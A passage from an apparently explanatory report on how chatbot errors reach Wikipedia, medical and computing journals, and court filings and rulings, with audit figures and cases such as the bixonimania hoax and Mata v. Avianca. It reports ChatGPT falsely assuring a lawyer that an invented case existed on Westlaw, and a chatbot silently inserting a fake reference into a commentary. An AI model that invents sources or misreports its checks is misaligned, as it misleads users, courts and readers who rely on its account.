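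The researchers also surveyed high school and college students in Vermont, who tended to give the opposite reason, saying that text seemed artificial when it was neutral and unemotional. Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this to the groups' different expectations. Both become suspicious when a text doesn't suit its setting, but students expect a friend to have opinions, while editors expect an encyclopedia not to.

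A Wikipedia editor who looks for inappropriate style would have no reason to question a false but flatly worded sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1874", but might well tag a true sentence about the bridge's "enduring legacy". As models get better at imitating an encyclopedic tone, or as users learn to ask for it, style will become a poorer guide to which articles need checking.

The reasons also changed over the ten months to September 2026. The share citing a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, while the share citing an outside authority rose above 80%. Early on, that authority was usually Wikipedia's essay on the signs of AI writing. From July, it was more often the noticeboard where the cleanup volunteers discuss cases. Most reasons that mentioned the noticeboard contained only a link to it.

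A likely explanation is that volunteers increasingly work through one contributor's edits at a time. Once they agree on the noticeboard that someone has been pasting in chatbot text, they can tag that person's other articles without explaining each one again. This saves time, but if that single judgment was wrong, so are all the tags based on it.

Morgenstern and colleagues do not say how many of the tags were correct. In controlled experiments, untrained people do little better than chance at recognising AI text, though the most active taggers have had plenty of practice. The researchers cite a test in which 14 AI detectors correctly identified human writing 96% of the time, but only 76% after machine translation into English. A high detector score on an OKA article would therefore be hard to interpret.

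#### From the tag to the source

According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup, volunteers are advised to look for odd wording or formatting, check whether the citations support the text, and then examine the same contributor's other recent additions. They can search an article's history for the edit that introduced a passage. A high AI-detector score is not enough to justify immediate deletion.

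The volunteers give the example of an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. Its AI-written passages cited real but off-topic German and French sources, and the French one was about another species. One volunteer has built an AI tool to find citations that don't match their claims, although Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

### How much AI text there is

In October 2024, researchers at Princeton University reported that about 5% of some 3,000 articles created that August appeared to involve AI. A 2026 paper estimated the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. The estimates are compatible because only the first is a share of newly created articles.

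The Princeton figure covers only new articles, all written well after ChatGPT came out. Established articles consist mostly of older text. If a tenth of an article's sentences date from after 2022 and a model wrote 5% of those, the model wrote 0.5% of the whole article. New articles also include many that editors soon delete, so a figure measured shortly after creation will be higher than one measured among the articles that remain.

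The Princeton researchers used AI detectors to classify individual articles, while the 2026 estimate relied on changes in how often certain words appear. Those changes can show an average shift across many articles but can't identify which ones caused it. Detectors mistake some human writing for AI, and one that did so for 1% of human articles would flag about 30 out of 3,000 even if nobody had used AI. Word counts can also mislead, because people may pick up words common in chatbot text without using a chatbot.

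The tagged share is much smaller. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles, so even if every tagged page were an article, less than 0.2% of them would be tagged. The tags cover only what volunteers have noticed and labelled. None of these figures is an error rate, since a passage written by a model may be accurate. The 2024 estimate is also too old to describe Wikipedia now, after two years of new models and new rules.

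### What a partial check proves

Suppose a reviewer checks five of the 40 claims in a translated article against their sources and finds nothing wrong. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses a simple model to work out how much that should reassure anyone about the other 35.

An article has *n* claims, of which *f* are false or unsupported, and the reviewer picks *b* of them at random. The article passes if none of the picked claims is bad. Writing C(*n*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*, the chance that a bad article passes is the number of selections that avoid every bad claim, divided by the number of all possible selections:

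chance of passing = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

For an article with 40 claims, two of them bad, and a reviewer who checks five, this is C(38, 5) / C(40, 5). There is an easier way to get the same answer. The article passes only if both bad claims are among the 35 that the reviewer leaves alone. The chance that one of them is there is 35/40, and if it is, the chance that the other is there too is 34/39:

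35/40 × 34/39 ≈ 0.76

So the bad article passes about 76% of the time. Suppose there are 200 articles, of which 100 are sound and 100 have two bad claims each. All 100 sound articles pass, and so do about 76 of the others. A pass therefore raises the chance that an article is sound only from 50% to about 57% (100 of 176).

Bańka and Chudziak call this 57% the predictive value of a pass. In general, if *p* is the chance that an article is sound before the check and *q* is the chance that a bad one passes, the value is:

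*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Longer articles make matters worse. The following figures assume two bad claims per bad article and an even chance at the start:

| Claims in the article | Chance that a bad article passes five checks | Chance that an article is sound if it passes | Checks needed to make that 80% | Checks needed to make that 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
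| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

To be 80% sure, the reviewer has to check half of the claims, however long the article is. A contributor can therefore make an article look better by adding true sentences. The two bad claims are still there, but the article is more likely to pass, and passing is weaker evidence that it is accurate. A chatbot can add 40 true sentences in seconds, but the reviewer has no more time to check them.

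Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations on sets of claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. The results closely matched the formula, but they were almost certain to, because the program chose claims at random and knew the correct labels. The simulations are evidence that the arithmetic is right, but they don't test whether Wikipedia's reviewers behave this way.

#### Where the assumptions matter

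In practice, reviewers check what looks odd rather than choosing at random. If bad claims tend to look odd, five checks will catch more of them than the formula predicts. But if a model's errors read as smoothly as the rest of its text, reviewers who follow their suspicions may do worse than if they had chosen at random. A confident tone could therefore do real damage even if it persuaded no one, by drawing reviewers' attention to the wrong sentences.

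The model also depends on the reviewer recognising every bad claim they check. If they notice only half the time, the bad article with 40 claims passes about 88% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that an article is sound from 50% to only 53%. A reviewer who only confirms that the cited book exists will never catch a claim the book doesn't support, so a pass is no evidence that the article is free of that fault, however many titles they look up.

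The translator's record matters too. If 90% of a translator's articles are sound, passing the five checks raises the chance that any one of them is sound to only about 92%, so most of the reader's confidence should come from the record rather than the checks.

Finally, the result depends on errors being rare within an article. In most of the student articles that Wiki Education's detector flagged, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Suppose 36 claims out of 40 are bad. A reviewer who picks two at random and opens the sources will miss the problem less than 1% of the time:

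4/40 × 3/39 ≈ 0.008

A quick check reliably catches wholesale pasting if the reviewer reads the source, but it often misses the occasional error in an otherwise careful translation. Such errors are presumably what remain after an OKA translator has corrected a quarter of the draft.

This limits how well the four-warning rule can work. Suppose a translator publishes five articles a week, or 130 in six months, and 13 of them each contain two bad claims among 40. If reviewers checked five claims in every article, they would catch about three of the 13 on average, but a block requires four warnings and then a further failure. In practice, volunteers will check far less. The rule should stop people who paste without reading, but someone who makes a serious mistake in every tenth article could continue for years.

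### Citations to retracted papers

A source can also be retracted after an editor has checked it. Journals typically retract papers because of fraud or a serious error, but the Wikipedia articles that cite them don't change until an editor notices. Researchers matched English Wikipedia's revision histories with the Retraction Watch database, a catalogue of retracted papers, and found that problematic citations of these papers lasted a median of more than three and a half years. Most were human mistakes, or weren't mistakes when the editor first added them. Anyone who looked could find a public notice of retraction, but an unsupported sentence from a chatbot comes with no such notice.

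## Scientific papers: an invented disease and references that do not exist

Wikipedia's editors count journal articles among their best sources, so a false statement in a journal can later reach the encyclopedia with a citation that looks reliable. Chatbot errors get into journals in two ways. A chatbot may repeat a falsehood that somebody planted on the web, or it may make something up itself. An invented eye disease shows how a planted falsehood gets into journals, and references to nonexistent papers show how often chatbots' own inventions do. This field evidence is mostly published text, which only occasionally shows what the writers believed.

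### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she knew developers train models on Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (unreviewed papers) about "bixonimania", an invented condition said to discolour the eyelids of people exposed to too much blue light.

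The team made the hoax easy to spot. *Bixonimania* (2024) is credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, and the lead author's surname and first name together translate as "lying loser". The title ends with "an r-BS design". The methods section describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals". Some have skin type Q, on a scale that runs from I to VI, and the "blue" light has the wavelengths of green, yellow and red. The funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. The reference list includes articles about bixonimania dated 2023, before the team had invented it.

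Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024 that the journal Nature collected. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids. In Osmanović Thunström's own tests, the chatbots began with conjunctivitis and allergies and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

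The r-BS preprint went online on 6 May 2024, so the April answers must have come from the blog posts or the other preprint. The chatbots had probably found these pages by searching the web. The answers appeared too soon for training to be a likely explanation, since developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a new model.

A chatbot that does this has summarised a false page correctly. To express well-founded doubt, it would have to judge how trustworthy the page is, which is a different task from assessing the reliability of its own memory. Professional-looking text may make the page harder to judge. Omar, a researcher quoted in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, told Nature that models hallucinate more when a text looks as if a doctor wrote it.

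#### The citation in Cureus

On 27 November 2024 the medical journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In its discussion section, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", citing the r-BS preprint.

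The preprint's abstract is more cautious. It describes the disease as "hypothesized to be linked" to blue light and ends by calling for more research into the mechanism. The Cureus paper presents the link without calling it a hypothesis and describes the research as already "underway". Other sentences in the preprint are much more confident, so the Cureus paper may have followed those. Still, its readers would not learn that the preprint contained any such caution.

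Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. In *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editor-in-chief explains that three references were irrelevant, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and that this led to a loss of confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the journal acted after Nature contacted it. Preprints.org withdrew the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April, almost two years after posting it.

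Nobody has shown that the researchers who cited the preprint used AI, and the retraction notice doesn't mention it. Osmanović Thunström connects such citations with researchers' growing reliance on AI, and a chatbot could well have suggested this one. But the reference gives the preprint's title, authors and web address correctly, and an ordinary search would have found the preprint, because its title contains "blue light" and the medical name for dark circles. The preprint was also useful to the researchers who cited it, because it seemed to explain their finding that patients with darker circles spent more time looking at screens.

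Whoever added the reference probably hadn't read the whole preprint, since the "made-up individuals" appear in its methods section. Someone who read only the abstract could have missed the joke.

Osmanović Thunström had the impression that the citation then made chatbots treat the disease as better established, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. She gives no measurements from before and after the citation.

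In March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When Nature asked again a few days later, ChatGPT described the disease as real. Tangermann also reports OpenAI's response that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. Two answers can't establish an error rate, but they show that a user who asked only once might have seen a sensible warning or none. The test would be hard to repeat now because bixonimania has its own Wikipedia article, and a chatbot that searches the web will probably find news reports of the hoax first.

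### How a model assembles a fake reference

A model can make up a reference even when no hoaxer has planted false information, because it writes references as it writes everything else, by predicting likely words. For a famous paper, the most likely words usually reproduce the real entry. For an obscure topic, they are the name of someone who publishes a lot in the field, a journal that covers it, and a title made of the field's usual terms. Each part can be genuine even though no such paper exists.

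*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a reference in a 2025 conference paper that credits an article called "AI for language learning" to three researchers and places it in a real journal, with a volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, and the link opens a paper about something else. In an editorial that Retraction Watch describes in *‘Give this paper a good review’*, at least nine of 31 references cited nonexistent works or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written.

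Fake references tend to borrow the names of eminent researchers. Zhao and colleagues matched the names in suspected fake references on arXiv to real researchers where they could. They found that these researchers had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. A likely reason is that prolific researchers' names appear more often in the text that models learn from.

A model can also damage a genuine reference. In July 2026, the American journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) explains that the commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, and asked it to format them as references, but had not checked the result. Complete inventions are more common, at least in one well-studied set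 of 100 fake references from a machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies the vast majority of these as entirely made up and a sizeable minority as altered versions of real references.

### How common fake references are

In May 2026, The Lancet published the largest audit of medical journals, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. It covered 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 fake references across 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked.

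*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the method. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the printed reference. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the title. A language model then filtered out harmless differences, such as shortened titles. Topaz told 林姿辰, a reporter for a Chinese business newspaper, that independent human checkers put the system's accuracy at 91%. Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated precision, so presumably about one flagged reference in 11 was genuine. The validation did not estimate how many fakes the system missed.

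The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references is rising fast. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a rate of one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

Zhao and colleagues used a different method on 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (an archive for social science and law) and PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz used. They searched for every title in three databases and counted those that matched nothing. Many unmatched references are real but badly printed or too obscure to be indexed, so the researchers took the unmatched share before ChatGPT as a baseline and treated any later excess as invented, without classifying individual references. This removes ordinary false alarms from the total if their rate has stayed the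 same.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four archives would have gained 146,932 fake references in 2025.

The two audits disagree widely about medical papers. Topaz's team found about 57 fakes per 10,000 papers in early 2026, and had checked about 39 references per paper:

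57 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.015%

Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is about 18 times the rate Topaz's team found, even though it is from an earlier month. Much of the gap probably comes from the 28.5 million references that Topaz's team left out because they had no identifier. Publishers often add identifiers by looking references up, and they can't find a paper that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more material that the databases don't cover. The true rate for medical papers may lie between the two, but both audits show a steep rise.

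Both also date the sharpest increase from mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Topaz attributes the lag to the 100 to 200 days between a medical paper's submission and its publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because arXiv usually posts papers within days and shows the same lag. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when chatbots gained web search and tools that collect references automatically, which fits the timing better.

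#### Conference papers

Sakai and colleagues examined every paper from three series of language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software looked for references to papers in the field's main archives and flagged those whose titles had no close match. In each of the 2,950 papers with flagged references, the researchers checked those references by hand until they found a fake or had checked them all. They found at least one fake in 295 papers.

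GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and confirmed the 100 fake references that Ansari later sorted. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that each had got past three to five referees. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a smaller audit in which people confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references.

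| Audit | Papers examined | False alarms | Share affected | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million in medicine | about 9% of flagged references | 1 in 277 papers, early 2026 | 1 in 2,828 in 2023 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million in four archives | estimated from older papers and subtracted | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 | rising, no plateau |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 in language technology | 90% of flagged papers, removed by hand | 2.59% of papers, 2025 | 0.28% in 2024 |
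| GPTZero | 4,841 at NeurIPS | total includes only confirmed fakes | about 1.1% of papers, 2025 | one year only |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | computing education | 94% of flagged references, removed by hand | 30 references in 14 papers | 3 fakes in 2025 and 17 in 2026 at the SIGCSE conference |

The false-alarm column shows why estimates made without human checking deserve little trust. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) estimated that 17% of references in recent surveys of AI research were fake. Re-examining the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files lowered the figure to about 0.14%. Nearly all the original "fakes" had come from faulty extraction and classification.

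### What a fake reference proves

A fake reference proves that the author didn't check the entry as printed, because nobody can open a paper that doesn't exist. It doesn't always prove that the author read nothing. The PNAS commentary has a reference list that Copilot garbled, but its authors may have read every paper on the original list.

A fake reference also does not prove that the sentence citing it is false. Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist, quotes a colleague who compares hallucinated references to typos that leave a paper's conclusions intact. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis partly agrees, because many citations support no specific claim. He argues that a long reference list has served largely to show that the author knows the field, because it took effort to compile. If he is right, a fake reference does little damage to the argument but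 is a reason to trust the author less. The editor of Cureus apparently reasoned this way, since one sentence about bixonimania has little bearing on measurements from 250 patients.

The audits do not separate good-faith users from fraudsters. Topaz told 林姿辰 about 11 papers in one journal that shared two authors, covered unrelated fields and contained a total of 15 fake references. This looks more like a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of ready-made papers, than like carelessness. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that carelessness is more typical. Most of the growth in unmatched references came from papers in which they made up less than a tenth of the list. The authors were also less experienced than those of comparable papers, and so less likely to notice that a title was unfamiliar. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023.

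There is even less evidence that a confident tone persuaded these authors. A reference hardly has a tone, though exact page numbers may reassure people in a similar way. One of the fake references that Sakai and colleagues reproduce did express doubt, describing a paper as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024". The reference still appeared at a conference in late 2025, by which time anyone could have checked whether the paper had come out. In this one example, a visible hedge evidently didn't help when nobody read the entry carefully.

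Topaz began his audit after he nearly published a fake reference himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary, and he checked the references because he knew that models hallucinate. He still missed a fake one that the chatbot had added without telling him, and a journal editor later questioned it. Like the students who used copyediting software, he was not misled by a confident answer. A calibrated model could have helped him only if it had pointed out the addition.

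A case at the Journal of Medical Ethics fits the usual explanation better. In May 2026 the journal retracted a paper whose only author, an American high-school student, had used AI to find and understand sources. Someone who relies on a chatbot to explain the literature presumably believes much of what it writes, but 李 and 梅 do not report what persuaded the author. The journal also found signs of peer-review manipulation, so the paper is poor evidence of what honest referees miss.

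### What publishers and conferences now check

When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The researchers asked publishers to check every reference at submission. The Science family of journals already uses automated checks. A spokesperson said the journals had found no fake references in their published papers, according to 李 and 梅, but that result depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked.

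Conferences have gone further:

- ACL ran an automated check on the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026. After people confirmed the results, it rejected more than 100 of them, and the authors had to submit again from the beginning.
- EMNLP arranged for GPTZero to check every reference in every 2026 submission, with senior organisers reviewing the flagged ones. A single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and bar all of the paper's authors from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027.
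- ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its ethics code and rejects the papers without review.

arXiv has introduced sanctions too, as The Decoder notes in *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The NeurIPS board was less decided in January 2026 about the papers in which GPTZero had found fakes. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) lists the choices it faced, from retracting the papers to letting authors correct them.

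ACL's result is the best evidence that checking works, because the software found fake references in more than 100 papers that referees had passed. The result does not show how many the software missed, and no one has yet shown that the threat of rejection makes authors more careful. An audit of the 2026 proceedings with Sakai and colleagues' method would help, since the 2025 figures are available for comparison.

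The checks still need people. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, of which 33 had something wrong with them. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. False alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where nearly every reference is real. Suppose that 39 of 10,000 references are fake, as on arXiv, and that RefChecker performs as it did in the test. It would catch about 38 fakes and flag about 5,050 real references:

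38 / (38 + 5,050) ≈ 0.7%

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged references would be fake. The test used only three documents, and the tools often misread references in the PDFs, so a publisher with clean files should do much better. Even Sakai and colleagues' software, which flagged only 0.55% of references, was wrong about nine in ten of the papers it flagged.

None of these tools would have caught the bixonimania reference, because the preprint existed at the address the Cureus paper gave. An author in a hurry can also satisfy them by replacing a fake reference with any real paper on the topic. The new reference will pass the check whether or not the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

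## Courts: invented cases in filings and rulings

Invented sources should be harder to get past a court than past a journal. Journal referees gain little by looking up references, but in a lawsuit the other side pays a lawyer to find faults in a filing, and the lawyer who signs the filing has a professional duty to check the law it relies on. Court cases are also field evidence, but judges can make people explain themselves under oath, so the record sometimes includes what a user claims to have believed.

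### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practiced for about 30 years, all in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used for work and believed was a "super search engine".

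Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes some of the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He later made requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made the cases up. Its first answer included the caveat that the outcome depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed, but this was also misleading, because courts generally read the treaty as setting a uniform limit.

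Peter LoDuca, Schwartz's colleague, who was admitted to practice in the federal court, signed the filing on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. He had checked it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of them. Judge Castel couldn't either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the text of the missing cases and submitted the excerpts it produced.

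One excerpt, from "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz found the cases convincing at the time, and his declaration, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, mentions the case captions, the judges' names, and the detailed facts and analysis that "sounded authentic". If that is true, he was reassured because the text looked like a court opinion, since it made little sense when read closely.

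Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it answered yes, according to Hackaday's *ChatGPT v. The Legal System* (2023). When he asked for its source, it apologised for any earlier confusion and replied that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. These are the main commercial legal databases, and neither contains the case.

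Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange, and only the first suggests that a confident reply settled his doubt. In May he swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which implied that he had asked before submitting the cases. In June he swore that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that ChatGPT's confident reply confirmed his suspicion. The screenshots he submitted were undated, and Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

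Schwartz also admitted that he had looked for Varghese and failed to find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to access. A failed search is a stronger warning than most hedges, but he explained it away because he assumed that ChatGPT must be finding its cases somewhere. He might have explained away a hedge about a single case too. A plain statement that ChatGPT could invent cases would have been more likely to alert him, because it would have contradicted that assumption.

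Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz mainly on what happened from April onwards, and noted that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. Schwartz may therefore have been a good-faith user in March. Castel concluded that by late April Schwartz knew the cases very probably didn't exist and avoided finding out.

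### Errors in judges' rulings

An invented case can do more damage in a ruling than in a filing, because a ruling decides somebody's rights and other lawyers may cite it. In each of these examples, someone used or apparently used AI to draft or research a court's order:

| Order | Who prepared it | What happened to the review | Who noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities case, New Jersey, June 2025 | Judge Julien Neals's intern did research with ChatGPT | The court published an early draft before the usual checks | Defence lawyers, 22 days later |
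| Challenge to a diversity law, Mississippi, July 2025 | Judge Henry Wingate's law clerk drafted it with Perplexity | The court published an early draft before the usual checks | The defendants, within three days |
| Divorce case, Georgia, May 2024 | Apparently the husband's lawyer | The trial judge signed it | The wife, on appeal |
| Murder case, Georgia | A prosecutor, using AI | The trial court adopted it | The state supreme court, which found faults in the prosecutor's filings |

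Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders and later explained them in letters for Senator Charles Grassley, whose committee oversees the federal courts. Neals (2025) blamed "human error" and wrote that the intern had broken an unwritten chambers rule against using AI for research. Wingate (2025) wrote that his clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise public information on the case. Both judges said their staff normally put every draft through several reviews, including a check with citation software, but had not done so with these drafts.

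According to the letters, nobody caught the errors because neither draft went through the usual review. The two cases therefore don't show how well that review works. The letters also do not cover whether the intern and the clerk believed what the AI had written, or whether they expected a later reviewer to check it.

Grassley (2025) lists the faults that defence lawyers found in the New Jersey opinion. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and gave the wrong outcomes for some of the cases it cited. Much of this is failed verification, which Wingate's new procedure should help catch, because a second clerk reviews each draft and staff print and attach every cited case.

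In October 2026, after the corrected order, an appeals court threw out an injunction that Wingate had issued in the Mississippi case and gave the case to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

In the divorce case, a wife wanted to reopen a judgment, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before divorcing her. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had already cited both in a filing, and she appears to have drafted the order too. Trial judges often sign orders written by one side's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals, cancelled the order about 13 months after the signing date given by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

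The wife's appeal brief had pointed out the two fake cases. The husband's lawyer didn't address this in her own brief, where 11 of 15 case citations were either fictitious or irrelevant, including one she used to claim legal fees. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. It made no finding on who had put the fake cases in the order and could only speculate that AI had written her brief.

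A murder case reached Georgia's supreme court in March 2026. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use in court* reports that the prosecutor admitted using AI to draft the state's briefs and the order denying the defendant a new trial. The justices raised the problem during oral argument.

Opposing lawyers can catch an invented case only if they look it up. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (June 2026), Amir described a judge who removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue. If neither side reads the cases cited, an invented one may well reach the ruling, and nobody will add that ruling to a list of known errors.

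### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, which sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from 12 October. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Worldwide, more than 800 entries involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

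Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and it does not track all fake citations. An error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. If a lawyer withdraws a fake case after a phone call from the other side, there will probably be nothing for him to find. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

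The database therefore counts only detected errors. Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. The 59% also doesn't show that self-represented people make more of these errors per filing than lawyers do. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered". That may be right for detected errors, but the count doesn't show how many went undetected.

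Even the recent trend is uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure will rise, and the earlier ones probably will too, because older decisions are still being added. The database grew by 150 entries between the October copy and Robert's article, and at most 117 of those were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were decisions from before it.

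Judges may also be losing interest in writing about fake cases. Suppose they learned of 924 in each quarter but wrote about 50% of them in the first and 40% in the third. The database would then show a fall from 462 to 370, close to the one Robert reports, even though judges knew about the same number of fakes in both quarters.

### Have sanctions and disclosure rules helped?

By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) says he had "naively assumed" that the publicity around *Mata* would stop many lawyers from making the same mistake.

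One reason may be that most of these lawyers lost little apart from their reputations. Only 158 of the 587 entries record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments is $3,000. A professional sanction is recorded in 116 entries. A lawyer who considered the risk might accept it to save hours on every brief.

Some courts have become much harsher. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The largest US total in Vaquill's copy is about $110,000.

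The best argument that sanctions work is that the quarterly count fell in 2026 while AI use was spreading. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and fewer are flagged for errors, the error rate may be falling faster than the count. However, Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline.

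The database could help to show whether sanctions or better models reduce the number of invented cases. Tougher penalties for lawyers should have little effect on people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose and many go to court only once. Better models should help both groups. If invented cases fell more steeply among lawyers, that would be some evidence that sanctions work, although lawyers may also have switched to better tools sooner.

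Sanctions may do more to change how lawyers act after they are caught. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A quick admission at least gets the fake case out of the record before a judge relies on it.

Disclosing that AI helped to write a brief warns the other side to check it, but a lawyer can comply with a disclosure rule without checking any citations. Some courts instead make filers vouch for their sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 rule requiring them to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This addresses the problem more directly, but US federal lawyers already certify, by signing a filing, that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Another declaration might not have stopped LoDuca, who signed under penalty of perjury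 without reading any of the cases.

People also can't disclose AI use that they haven't noticed. In late 2026 a senior British prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian article quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). She may not have thought of a web search as using AI, though the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

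Comparing courts with and without such rules would be the obvious test. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it did not systematically track these incidents nationally, so researchers would have to assemble much of the data themselves.

### Carelessness and misplaced belief

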